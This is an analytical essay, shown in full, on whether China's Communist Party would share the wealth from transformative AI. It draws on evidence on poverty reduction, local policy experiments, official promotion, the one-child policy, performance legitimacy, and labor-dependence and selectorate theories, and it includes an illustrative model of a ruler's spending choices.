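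Ravallion used older historical data and a lower poverty line than the World Bank's $1.90. By that measure, poverty fell from 87.5 percent in 1950 to 41.6 percent in 1980 in China, and from 73.3 to 0.3 percent in Taiwan and South Korea combined. If China's rate had fallen by as many percentage points as its neighbors' did, 14.5 percent of its people would have been poor in 1980 (87.5 − 73.3 + 0.3). He estimates that Mao's policies account for the other 27 points, about two-thirds of China's poverty in 1980.

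China took 10 to 20 years after 1980 to reach the level that this comparison implies for 1980. It got there by 1990 on a poverty line of $0.90 a day and by 2003 on a line of $1.40. On either line, China had closed at least half of the gap by 1990.

The method assumes that, under similar policies, poverty in China would have fallen as fast as in Taiwan and South Korea. That is open to doubt because, in 1950, 55 percent of working-age people in South Korea and 29 percent in Taiwan had finished primary school, compared with only 7 percent in mainland China. Ravallion accepts that this could have slowed China down, but notes that capital was scarcer there and might have earned higher returns. As a check, he applied the same calculation to periods before 1950, when Mao's policies should have made little difference. The average effect was 1 point, though single periods ranged from −6 to +8. An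 error of that size would change the 27-point estimate but not eliminate it.

The dispute over prices in 1980 also affects how much credit the Party deserves for the gains. Sullivan and colleagues, who priced a basket of basic needs, put extreme poverty in China at only 13 percent in 1981. If they are right, Mao's policies left much less extreme poverty than Ravallion thinks, but the reforms also had much less of it to remove. On either account, the Party's achievement after 1978 looks smaller than the headline figure, either because the reforms removed less poverty or because Mao's policies had left much of the poverty they removed.

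The comparison with Taiwan and South Korea is about economic policy rather than democracy. Ravallion considers it naive to think that China's leaders would have accepted elections in 1950, and Taiwan's ruling party introduced broader representation only in the late 1980s. His estimate suggests that rapid gains for poor people did not require the Communist Party. The Party's rivals in Taiwan achieved them earlier, with policies that the Party later partly adopted.

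China's boom was also more unusual for its length than for how well it reached poor people. The World Bank calculates that each 1 percent of growth in GDP per person lowered the poverty rate by about 0.27 percentage points. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa all had significantly larger reductions for the same growth. Between 1990 and 2010, rising inequality in China kept the poverty rate 6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The record is therefore stronger evidence of the Party's ability to produce growth than of an unusual willingness to share it.

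None of this made China's growth automatic, since most poor countries also had a low base and many stayed poor. According to Ravallion, about two-thirds of people in China lived on less than $1 a day in 1981, compared with about 40 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2004 the Chinese rate had fallen below 10 percent, while the African rate was still about 40 percent. Over that period, the number of poor people fell by 500 million in China and rose by 130 million in Africa.

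Africa faced obstacles that China did not, including greater inequality, more children per adult and weaker state institutions. China in 1978 also had better schooling and health than was typical for its income. Its primary school enrollment rate was 96 percent, and many farmers still knew how to work their own land. The Party under Mao deserves part of the credit because it had expanded schools and health care. These advantages made poverty easier to escape in China than in many other countries.

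Even so, someone had to end the policies that were holding the country back. Local officials stood to lose power when the communes broke up, and some national leaders still believed in collective farming. The Party overcame that resistance and then kept growth going for four decades, long after the country had recovered what it lost under Mao. The second step of the development argument therefore holds, because the Party helped cause the gains. But it had also caused some of the poverty they removed, and it relied on methods that had already worked in nearby economies.

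### What happens to pay when machines do routine work

China has already automated many jobs, which gives some idea of what happens when workers lose the bargaining power that raised their wages. In SOAS's *How automation is reshaping social mobility in China*, the economist Wenjun Wang reports research on jobs that machines can easily take over. The study measures how much of an occupation is routine work, such as assembly or basic clerical tasks, rather than how many robots an employer has installed.

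Workers in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher earn roughly 10 percent less. The gap is about 12 percent for the lowest-paid tenth of workers and 20 percent for the highest-paid tenth.

Coming from a rich family does little to keep workers in routine occupations at the top of the income range. Among people born into the richest quarter of families, about 89 percent of those who entered occupations with few routine tasks stayed in the top quarter, compared with 1.4 percent of those who entered highly routine occupations. People from poor families who took routine jobs also had little chance of moving up. Wang calls this "downward equalization" because workers from different backgrounds end up closer together, in the middle and lower parts of the income range.

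Automation alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 89 against 1.4 percent. Clerical and assembly jobs often pay less than professional ones even where they are not at risk of automation, and people who enter them may differ in education or ability. The income figures have the same weakness, since they link routine work to lower pay and poorer prospects but do not isolate how much of the loss machines caused.

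These workers could also look for other jobs. Manufacturing employment in China peaked at 148 million in 2013 and fell by 8.5 million over the next four years, according to the World Bank, while service employment grew. By 2019 just over half of migrant workers had service jobs. Transformative AI could do most of that work too, so workers who lost one job would have far fewer other jobs to move to.

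## Policy experiments, promotion incentives and uncorrected mistakes

If AI left most people without paid work, the Chinese government would need a new way to support them, and nobody knows which way would work best. Admirers of the Party say that after 1978 it tried policies in a few places, kept those that worked and dropped the rest, and that it would handle AI the same way. One can test this claim by looking at how the Party ran its trials, which officials it promoted, and how long it kept harmful policies.

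### From a local trial to a national policy

The rural factories that hired so many former farmers owed their expansion partly to a vague instruction. The State Council's 1979 guidelines on commune-run enterprises neither endorsed nor forbade new ones. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2023) describes how the guidelines told local governments to act "according to local conditions" as long as they respected socialist principles, and how officials in some areas cautiously tried out new enterprises. The results surprised the central leaders, including Deng, and convinced the State Council. In 1984 it declared that these enterprises were part of the collective economy and deserved help, and their number jumped across the country.

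The procedure later became more formal. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that a central ministry usually publishes guidelines and picks provinces, which then choose the cities or counties to take part. Each local government writes its own plan. After one or more rounds, the central government either extends the policy to the whole country or lets the trial lapse, seldom announcing a failure. Carbon trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide, began in five large cities and two provinces in 2011 and became national in 2021. A plan to insure farmers against catastrophes began in 2017 and reached 14 provinces, but was not extended further.

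*Experimentation under Hierarchy*, by the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008), gave China's method of policy experimentation its usual name. He defines it as a process that legitimizes local initiative while central leaders keep final control. He studied the reform of state-owned companies. Powerful interests opposed it and many in the Party disliked it on ideological grounds, but successive local trials let reformers change the rules without first winning the argument nationally.

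Ang calls China's approach under Deng "directed improvisation". In Vimi Wang's interview *Who Gets to Explain Development?* (2026), she explains that the central government stopped trying to plan everything. It set directions and incentives and spread what worked, while local officials improvised. She thinks Deng's system succeeded because it borrowed features of democracy, including accountability, competition and partial limits on power. She does not think this proves that autocracy made China rich, since Mao was an autocrat too. Anyone who relies on the Party's pragmatism therefore has to show that those democratic features will still exist when transformative AI arrives.

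Both accounts give the central government a large role. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* disputes this, arguing that many important reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials. Household farming, which some villagers began against official policy, fits this description well. The paper also finds that changes from below were associated with faster productivity growth, and changes from above with faster capital accumulation.

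If much of the Party's skill lay in tolerating what people had already started, that skill may be of little use to people without work. Villagers could divide up the land and show that it produced more before the government approved, but people who own no data centers cannot start sharing the income from AI on their own.

### Where the trials took place

A local trial shows what a policy would do nationally only if the trial areas resemble the rest of the country. China's planning commission likewise says that trial sites should be fairly representative. To check whether they were, Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions. For each experiment, they compared GDP per person in the year before the trial between the areas that took part and those that did not.

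In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the trial areas were richer on average than other areas, and the difference was statistically significant in about half of the experiments. Ambition explains part of this pattern. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more trials, and those whose trials succeeded were about 22 percent more likely to be promoted. Personal ties also mattered, since a ministry gave a province 29 percent more trials when someone who had worked in that province became the minister. Areas with recent unrest were less likely to host a trial, especially when the central government chose the sites.

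Local leaders also tried hard to make the trials succeed. Each experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant area by about 5 percent, but other counties did not spend more when the policy went national. The central government therefore often judged a policy by how it worked in a rich place with extra money and an ambitious leader.

The central government did not fully correct for trial areas' other advantages when it chose which policies to adopt nationally. Wang and Yang looked at counties whose land-sale revenue rose because of their terrain and national interest rates, which were unrelated to the policy on trial. If a county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy it was testing became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. After the national rollout, a policy's effect on local growth was on average 74 percent smaller outside the trial areas.

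One trial gave counties more control over their budgets. Richer counties gained and poorer ones lost, but the early rounds were mostly in richer counties, so the losses were easy to miss. Later rounds brought in many poorer counties. The trial eventually covered 1,246 counties over more than a decade, and ended in 2015 without a national rollout. Wang and Yang project that a rollout would have brought no net gain. If the government learned this from the later rounds, experimentation worked, though slowly.

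The study does not compare China's experiments with having no experiments at all, and even badly chosen trials may prevent some disasters. About 46 percent of completed experiments never became national policy, so the government did not approve everything it tested. But the bias favored policies that suited richer areas. If the government tested payments to people who had lost work to AI, it would probably learn most about places like Shenzhen and least about poor inland counties with little revenue of their own.

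### What officials gained by delivering growth

Economists have often explained China's boom by its officials' career incentives. If the Party promoted leaders whose areas grew fastest, ambitious officials would compete to produce growth. Li and Zhou (2005) tested this in *Political turnover and economic performance*, using data on top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

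In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu used the biographies of members of the Central Committee, the Party's elite body of a few hundred people, and reached a different result. As Washington Monthly reported, they found no evidence that strong growth brought an official higher rank at any Party congress since the reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue an official's province collected did help.

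The studies conflict less directly than they seem to. Li and Zhou examined whether provincial leaders were promoted or lost their posts, using data that end in 1995. Shih and his co-authors examined who rose in rank within the Party's elite, where an official can take a bigger job without gaining rank. MacroPolo, a research group that studied Chinese politics, suggests that the level of office also matters. Connections to the top leader strongly improve an official's chance of joining the Central Committee, while growth and revenue seem to count for more at lower levels. This is consistent with the benefit that local leaders gained from successful policy trials.

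The evidence that the Party rewards results is therefore weakest at the top, where leaders would decide who controls the income from AI. At lower levels, the Party mainly rewarded output and revenue rather than the incomes of poor residents. During the reform era, an official who wanted growth usually had to attract employers. A highly automated data center could bring growth and revenue while hiring few people. Officials would still have good reason to attract one, but no new reason to help residents who had lost their jobs. The Party could add household income to its targets, but its past rewards for growth do not guarantee that it would.

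### The one-child policy

The same machinery can enforce a harmful policy for a long time. In 1980 the Party began to limit most couples to one child, and it kept a version of the limit until the end of 2015. The policy drew on the work of Song Jian, a missile scientist, and his colleagues, who projected China's population a century ahead and calculated how few births would keep it at a size they considered sustainable. Yet the average number of children per woman had already fallen by about half during the 1970s, under a milder campaign for later marriage and fewer births.

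Officials fined families that broke the one-child policy and sometimes forced women to have abortions or sterilizations. Many parents wanted a son, and some aborted girls. By the mid-2000s, about 120 boys were born in China for every 100 girls. The policy also made the population age faster, leaving fewer young workers to support each retired person.

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other*, the writer Dan Wang describes the one-child policy as social engineering by a state that treats society like a building project. He says Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had birth planning but did not press rural people as hard. Births still fell steeply in all three, which suggests that they would have kept falling in China without such harsh enforcement.

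In a trial that began in 1985, the Party let rural couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, have two children if they married late and waited between births. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than the country's, but the national one-child limit stayed in place for another three decades. The Party let officials adjust how they applied the limit but not abandon it. Many rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. By Ang's count, 40 percent of central directives on family planning under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, used vague language or invited local adaptation.

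Local officials had strong reasons to keep enforcing the one-child policy. Birth quotas were among the targets that could rule out promotion if officials missed them, however well they did on everything else. The harm was also slow to appear in economic statistics. A bad farm policy can reduce the next harvest, but a fall in births takes about twenty years to reduce the number of workers. The Party moved to a two-child limit only after the working-age population had begun to shrink, so it may have acted because the economy needed more workers rather than because of what the policy had done to families.

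This case weakens the argument from pragmatism more than an ordinary policy failure would, because the Party had experts, a local trial and millions of affected families to learn from and still took 35 years to change course.

### Experimentation under Xi

Many scholars think the Party has become less able to correct itself since 2012. *Political Governance*, from Harvard's Fairbank Center, argues that Xi's concentration of power has left less room for policy experiments and dissent. *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports that strict penalties have led local officials to stop experimenting and concentrate on compliance.

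Wang and Yang found that the number of new national policy experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. They attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of their local branches. The government still started far more experiments in 2020 than in the 1980s and 1990s, when it averaged fewer than ten a year. Some of the most important reforms date from those decades, so the number of experiments is a poor measure of how much a government is willing to change.

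*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, by Heffer and Schubert (2023), even found an increase in local experimentation. They analyzed more than 3,000 regulations that ten cities issued between 2010 and 2019. The share that authorized, requested or built on trials dipped early in Xi's rule and then generally rose. They argue that officials used to choose whether to experiment, whereas they now risk punishment if they don't. In 2013 the head of the commerce bureau in Foshan, a southern city, advertised government jobs for foreigners, who would help attract investors, and asked for approval only three months later. Under Xi, officials have become more likely to seek permission first. *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, by Tsai and Lin, likewise describes a process in which a central document gives local governments approval before they draw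 up their own policies.

Ang also sees continuity. In her study of nearly 5,000 central directives, the share with flexible wording peaked in 2015, under Xi, although her data end in 2017, just before he removed the presidential term limit. In *Is China's bureaucracy holding steady under Xi?* (The China Project, 2022), she argues that Xi wants competent, adaptable officials, but to serve his own agenda. By 2026, in an interview with Vimi Wang, she was calling his rise a "structural break". She still finds plenty of improvisation in technology, where the government knows that it wants to catch up but not which products will succeed. She says repression replaces improvisation where political stability is at stake, and her example is zero-COVID, the attempt to stop every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, which lasted until late 2022.

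The car industry shows how the Party can learn from failure when its own goal is at stake. In Patel's interview *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, the economic analyst Arthur Kroeber describes how China made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with local firms from the early 1990s, hoping that the local firms would learn to compete. Most of the local firms collected dividends and kept relying on their partners' technology. After about 25 years, China was hardly closer to having world-class makers of conventional cars. Officials still wanted a strong car industry, but they had meanwhile turned to a completely different method. They subsidized electric vehicles, a field where foreign companies had less of a lead, and this worked much better.

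Victor Shih, who co-wrote the study of the Central Committee, doubts that anyone can now correct Xi himself. In Patel's interview *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih says that members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, used to debate as formal equals and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Many decisions have since moved to smaller policy groups that Xi leads, where most of the others rank below him and nobody dares to disagree. Local governments also have less freedom to spend, because the central government took over the most lucrative taxes from 1994 and the land market collapsed around 2022.

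Asked why zero-COVID lasted so long, Shih answered that the Party will accept worse results to avoid losing any of its power, even when its survival is not in danger. He does not think the leaders are ignorant, since experts brief them often and Xi asks unscripted questions. Dan Wang puts more weight on the habit of treating society as something to engineer. Their explanations are compatible, and both imply that the Party adapts least readily when a better policy would require it to give up some control.

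Xi wants to beat the United States in AI, but the technology could also threaten the Party's control. Shih cites a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier responsible for technology, said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih thinks the Party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, could use AI to take power from it. Local officials and companies are therefore likely to have considerable freedom to build and apply AI, but very little say over who controls the most powerful systems.

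### Trials and irreversible decisions

The main advantage of a local trial is that it keeps mistakes small. If household farming had reduced the harvest in a few villages, officials could have stopped it there. Some policies for sharing AI wealth would suit this method. The government could pay residents of ten cities a monthly dividend, vary the amount, and adjust the payments after seeing the results. The Party has considerable experience running local trials, though it would probably choose rich cities for this one.

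A local policy experiment could not test in the same way who should control AI systems and the income they produce. If one county replaced nearly all its workers with machines, its residents could still look for jobs elsewhere, and the national government would still depend on workers in the rest of the country. The trial could show how officials treat a small group of unemployed people, but not how they would treat the population if nearly everyone in the country were out of work.

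A national mistake might also be hard to undo. If a small group of leaders controlled the AI systems and kept most of the income, they would have a strong interest in preventing change, and other people might have little power to force it. This danger would exist in any country, but it is greater where one person already has the final word on most policies.

Policy experiments may also be too slow. The average experiment in Wang and Yang's data took 2.25 years to end or become national policy, and carbon trading took ten. If AI replaced most workers within a few years, the important decisions about ownership could come before the first trials had finished. The Party's usual methods would be most likely to help in a slower transition, which would allow more trials.

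Deng's experimental approach is often summed up as "crossing the river by touching the stones". But even a perfect system of trials would only help the Party reach goals it had already chosen. The one-child policy reduced births and zero-COVID suppressed outbreaks for a long time, but their failures came largely from putting one target ahead of almost everything else people cared about. A skilled government could efficiently share AI wealth if it wanted to, or direct it to the military or to industries it favored.

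The Party changed its goals in December 1978 after Mao's death and a struggle over who would succeed him, not as the result of a local trial.

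## Why a ruling party shares wealth, and what changes when workers are not needed

The development argument holds only if the Party's reasons for raising living standards would persist once the economy no longer depends on people's work. A ruling party might have at least four such reasons. Citizens' work produces income that the government taxes, so money spent on schools or roads can return as revenue. Poor and angry people may strike, riot or back a rival leader. People whose lives are improving may accept that the government has a right to rule. Leaders may also want citizens to live well for its own sake or because they believe in socialism.

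In the reform era, all four reasons usually favored the same policies. When the Party let farmers keep more of the harvest, output rose, food shortages in the cities became less likely, and leaders had a success to point to. The policy also helped poor villagers, which would have pleased any leader who cared about them. Decades of such decisions can't show how much each reason mattered, because a leader with only one or two of them would often have done the same thing.

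### Performance legitimacy

People regard a government as legitimate when they think it has a right to rule and feel they ought to obey it, even if they dislike its policies. The sociologist Max Weber named three sources of this belief: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and impersonal laws and procedures. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, argues that none fits China today, because the 1911 revolution ended rule by emperors, Mao's death ended rule by charisma, and powerful individuals still count for more than laws.

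Several scholars, including Dingxin Zhao and Yuchao Zhu, think the Party draws legitimacy from its results. Zhao's *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes legitimacy based on values, accepted procedures such as elections, and the state's capacity to provide public goods. According to The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy*, Zhu traces the Party's original claim to rule partly to citizens' acceptance of its revolutionary message. Economic growth and China's rising influence abroad later became more important to that claim.

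If results are the Party's main claim to rule, it has a lasting reason to respond when people suffer. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes China's success to this pressure. When a policy has bad effects, the Party has to change it quickly, and it can do so because the Chinese state has long been able to act independently of groups in society. On this view, leaders who let AI impoverish most of the population would soon have to reverse course. The one-child policy fits the theory poorly, since the Party took 35 years to abandon it.

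The theory also implies that the Party's rule should be at risk when growth slows. Growth fell from about 10 percent a year in the 2000s to about 5 percent by the mid-2020s, mostly under Xi, and Party rule survived. Defenders can answer that 5 percent is still a good result and that most households kept getting richer. That is fair, but it means China has not yet provided a hard test of the theory, because living standards there have not fallen for a long period since 1978.

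The Party may also have other ways to justify its rule. Perry points out that Weber wanted to explain why people keep obeying governments that perform badly. In 2015 Wang Qishan, then head of the Party's anti-corruption campaign, said the Party's legitimacy came from history and the choice of the people. The political scientist Bruce Gilley and a co-author analyzed 168 Chinese articles on the subject and found that ideology remained a leading proposal for justifying Party rule in future. In *Xi Jinping's search for legitimacy*, an interview with Lizzi Lee, the legal scholar Taisu Zhang sees the basis of legitimacy shifting from performance toward legality.

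Nationalism might serve the same purpose, although Dingxin Zhao describes mass nationalism in China after Mao as weakly developed. Repression could also make up for some lost support. Support for the Party is high in surveys, but Perry cautions that nobody can know for certain what people think where they can't speak freely. She argues that a serious effort to reduce the gap between rich and poor would give the Party a stronger claim to rule than its version of history does.

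Transformative AI would weaken this motive in two ways. First, a government with the world's best AI could seek legitimacy through scientific discoveries, safe streets and military strength, none of which requires giving households money. Second, leaders would have less need for public approval if AI made an extremely coercive police state cheap to run. Leaders want legitimacy partly because people who reject a government are hard to govern, and Perry thinks only the most coercive police states can last long without it.

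### The objection in full

The best-known version of the labor-dependence objection is *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. It argues that governments and large companies in general look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, through votes or credible threats. On this account, governments pay for schools, courts and safety nets largely because citizens who have them produce more.

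Drago and Laine think AI would be more like oil than like earlier machines. Plows and steam engines made workers more productive, but AI that replaced workers could earn money for its owners without their employing many people. It would also need immense capital, and a few companies and governments would control it. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and their customers. Drago and Laine would treat a large shift toward such income as a sign that the problem had begun. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5 percent of government revenue across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

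That measure would need some adjustment for China, which raises little from personal income tax. The Chinese treasury depends on workers mainly through taxes on the goods they make and buy and on the firms that employ them. A fall in the value of labor would still end this dependence, but it might not show up as a fall in income tax revenue.

Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human to do them. But Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still want human teachers, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no economic reason to fund schools. Companies would not necessarily protect people to keep them as customers, either. Households buy things mostly with their wages, and if the wages stopped, companies could sell to each other, to governments and to whoever owned land, energy and machines.

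*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to police and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to serve in its police and army. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so rulers can't treat their families and communities too badly. Better surveillance and autonomous weapons would make rulers less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because no state has ever existed without it.

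*The Intelligence Curse* cites research by MacInnes and colleagues on similar effects of weapons in the ancient world. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so armies grew, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse these changes if a few people controlled them.

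In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) makes a related argument about elections. He starts from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more than they fear voters. Industrialization brought workers together in cities, gave many of them military training, and made strikes expensive. It also made elites less afraid of voters, since a factory is harder to divide up than an estate and its owner benefits from public schools.

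Automation would undo much of this. Strikes and refusal to serve in the army would lose their force, and the government might use machines to suppress protests. Many people would depend on welfare payments and might demand far more redistribution, so elites would also have more to lose by giving them a vote. Garfinkel warns that such theories are hard to confirm. China did not become democratic when it industrialized, but the reasoning also applies to smaller concessions governments make to keep people working and calm.

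None of these writers shows that governments always follow their economic incentives, and Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist those incentives for a long time. The objection is strongest against using the reform era as evidence, because the Party then had material reasons to do most of what its admirers credit to its values.

### Whose support a ruler has to buy

In 2003 the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out selectorate theory, which puts similar reasoning into mathematical form. It assumes that leaders want first to stay in power, and second to control as much money as possible. The "selectorate" is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The coalition is about half the voters in a direct presidential election, but may be a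 few hundred officials and generals in a dictatorship.

The cheapest way to reward a coalition depends on its size. Suppose a road costs 5 million yuan and is worth 10 yuan to each person in a country. A leader with 1,000 supporters could instead give each of them 5,000 yuan, which they would much prefer. With 600,000 supporters, the same money would come to only about 8 yuan each, so the leader would do better to build the road. People outside the coalition can use the road too, which is why the theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions will do more for the public.

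Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the threat of revolution and separate revenue that depends on citizens' work from revenue that does not. With slightly different symbols, the government's budget has to satisfy:

R + tNf(g) ≥ pg + Wz

The right side is spending. The government buys an amount g of public goods at price p and gives each of the W members of the coalition a private reward z. The left side is revenue. Each of the N taxpayers produces f(g), which rises with public goods because healthy, informed people work more productively. The government takes a share t of what they produce. R is revenue that requires almost no work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid.

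When a leader neglects public goods, workers produce less and the government collects less tax from them (tNf(g)), but it loses very little of the income that doesn't depend on workers (R). Transformative AI would move much of a government's income from the first source to the second, so a leader would lose less revenue by neglecting public goods.

The source of revenue also affects how a leader responds to the threat of revolt. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that a leader can make people better off or make it harder for them to organize, for example by restricting the press and public meetings. Such restrictions also hurt the economy, so they are most attractive to leaders who don't need to tax it. In the 2008 paper's data, governments with labor-free revenue tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting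 public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while those without it tended to provide more public goods and democratize.

China does not fit the theory well. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, point out that a small elite ruled China both before and after 1978, with very different results for the population. Reformers kept the elite about the same size but changed who belonged to it, giving more influence to provincial officials who gained from markets. Small elites also governed Taiwan and South Korea while those economies grew quickly, and North Korea while its economy declined. Hanson and Gallagher conclude that what the elite's members want matters more than its size.

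They also criticize the theory for treating political freedom and public services as a single package. East Asian governments often provided schools and health care while repressing their opponents. In China, officials have often paid striking workers what they were owed and imprisoned the organizers. The theory expects rulers to cut public goods that help people organize, but a monthly payment does little to help people organize, so a ruler with advanced AI could censor the press and still pay everyone a generous income.

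So a small elite will not necessarily neglect everyone else. But the successes that Hanson and Gallagher describe depended on workers. Taiwan and South Korea invested in education and health as part of their export-led growth strategies, and Chinese officials competed for foreign companies that came partly for cheap labor. These cases show that small elites can choose broad growth when growth requires many productive people.

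### A simple model of the ruler's choice

Suppose a ruler has one more yuan to spend, either on citizens or on the best alternative. The ruler spends it on citizens if:

G + U + C > V

- G is the revenue the ruler gains because citizens produce more. If a yuan spent on schools eventually adds 4 yuan to output, and the state collects a fifth of that, G is 0.80.
- U is the value of reduced unrest. It equals the fall in the ruler's chance of losing power, multiplied by how much the ruler would lose. Most of the benefit of performance legitimacy belongs here.
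- C is the value the ruler puts on citizens' welfare for its own sake, whether from sympathy or from socialist belief.
- V is the value to the ruler of the best alternative, such as weapons, data centers or rewards for loyal officials.

The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

| Value to the ruler of one more yuan | Reform era | Transformative AI | Transformative AI, with few good alternatives |
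|---|---|---|---|
| Added output (G) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reduced unrest (U) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Direct concern (C) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best alternative (V) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Does the ruler spend it on citizens? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the reform-era column, G and U add up to 1.05, so even a ruler with no concern for citizens would have spent the yuan on them. The ruler's actions alone therefore don't show whether C was zero or large, which is the main difficulty with using the reform era to predict how the Party would behave once G had almost disappeared. Governments that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because they too can earn money without much work from most citizens.

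AI would reduce G more reliably than anything else in the model. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work Bueno de Mesquita and Smith discuss, compared a settled autocrat to a bandit who stays in one place, and who steals less at a time and protects his victims so that he can steal from them again. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, likewise models a selfish ruler who may invest in public goods that make the economy more productive. In both accounts, a selfish ruler has a reason to treat people well only while they produce something worth taking.

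U could rise before it fell. If AI replaced office workers several years before it replaced soldiers and police, the government would face many angry people while still depending on human officers to control them. That would give it a strong reason to pay people. The reason would weaken once machines could do most of the policing. The order in which AI took over jobs could therefore affect how much the government shared, even if its leaders' values never changed.

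AI need not change C. A leader who sincerely wanted everyone to prosper could use it to achieve that on a scale no earlier government could afford. But sharing would depend far more on C than before, and C depends on who is in charge. With G and U at 0.05 each and V still at 1.00, the ruler would share only if C exceeded 0.90, six times its value in the table.

### Sharing when output is a hundred times larger

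The best reply to the labor-dependence objection is that AI could make China so rich that sharing would take only a very small part of its output. If output grew 100-fold, 1 percent of it would equal everything China produces today. Chinese households now consume about two-fifths of national output, so 0.4 percent of the larger output would maintain their present consumption. Giving them the whole 1 percent could raise average consumption to two and a half times its present level and leave the ruler 99 percent for other uses.

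This reply requires very little kindness. Suppose a ruler gives citizens' welfare 1 percent of the weight in every decision and the state's own projects 99 percent. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on either brings the same additional satisfaction. If Y is total output and s is the amount that goes to citizens, the ruler chooses s to make this as large as possible:

0.99 ln(Y − s) + 0.01 ln(s)

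The answer is s = 0.01Y, so citizens get 1 percent of output however large output becomes. In today's economy that would leave people starving, but after 100-fold growth it would make them considerably richer than they are now. Likewise, in the last column of the table, V falls as the best projects receive all the money they can use, so a small C is enough.

But V might not fall. Drago and Laine reply that neither competition nor greed has an "intrinsic stopping point", and note that international tensions have risen even though the world is richer than ever. Military power is the clearest example, because its value depends on what rivals have. If China and the United States each became 100 times richer and spent 100 times as much on weapons, neither would be any safer, and each would still have a reason to spend more.

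Even so, giving citizens 1 percent of output might put a country at only a small disadvantage in such a contest. Suppose two rivals of equal size can each double their economies every year by reinvesting everything. If one gives its citizens 1 percent of output, it grows 99 percent a year instead. After ten years, its economy is 974 times its original size and its rival's is 1,024 times. That gap of about 5 percent could matter in an evenly matched war but probably would not decide most conflicts.

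The early years would be more dangerous. If AI had replaced many workers but output had only doubled, keeping household consumption at its present level would still take about a fifth of output. A government that believed it was in a race could be tempted to spend much of that money on the race instead. Drago and Laine similarly argue that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might fall behind a state that did not. The reply that sharing would be cheap therefore works best if people keep their wages, savings or political influence until output has grown many times over.

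The payments might also cost more than they appear to. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, whose supply can't easily grow 100-fold, so an income equal to today's might no longer cover the rent on the same home. Even a low cost wouldn't persuade leaders who think the payments themselves are harmful, and Xi's criticism of "welfarism" suggests he might be one of them.

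The reply makes mass destitution seem less likely if growth is enormous, the ruler cares somewhat about citizens, and competition is not desperate. It is a much weaker reason to expect the gains to be shared broadly, since the other 99 percent could go to the government or a small elite.

### Whether security makes rulers kinder

Some of the forum writers who discuss a Party-led future hope that a ruler nobody could overthrow would treat people better. In the model, a safe ruler can spend less on police and on keeping generals loyal, so V may fall, but U also falls close to zero. Whether citizens gain depends on how much the ruler cares about them compared with the ruler's remaining ambitions.

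*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) gives a reason for pessimism. A new leader does not know which supporters to trust and learns gradually, replacing those who seem disloyal. The supporters who remain become more confident of keeping their positions, so they stay loyal for smaller rewards. They are also more willing to put down a revolt, which makes a revolt less likely. The leader can then spend less on both supporters and the public and be safer than before.

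The researchers tested this with data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for changes in income, population and the size of the ruling coalition. As leaders went from their first to their tenth year in office, a combined score for public services, private favors and freedom of assembly fell by about 0.13 standard deviations. Freedom of assembly alone fell by about 0.17 standard deviations. Torture and press restrictions increased, but a broader measure of political terror showed no clear change.

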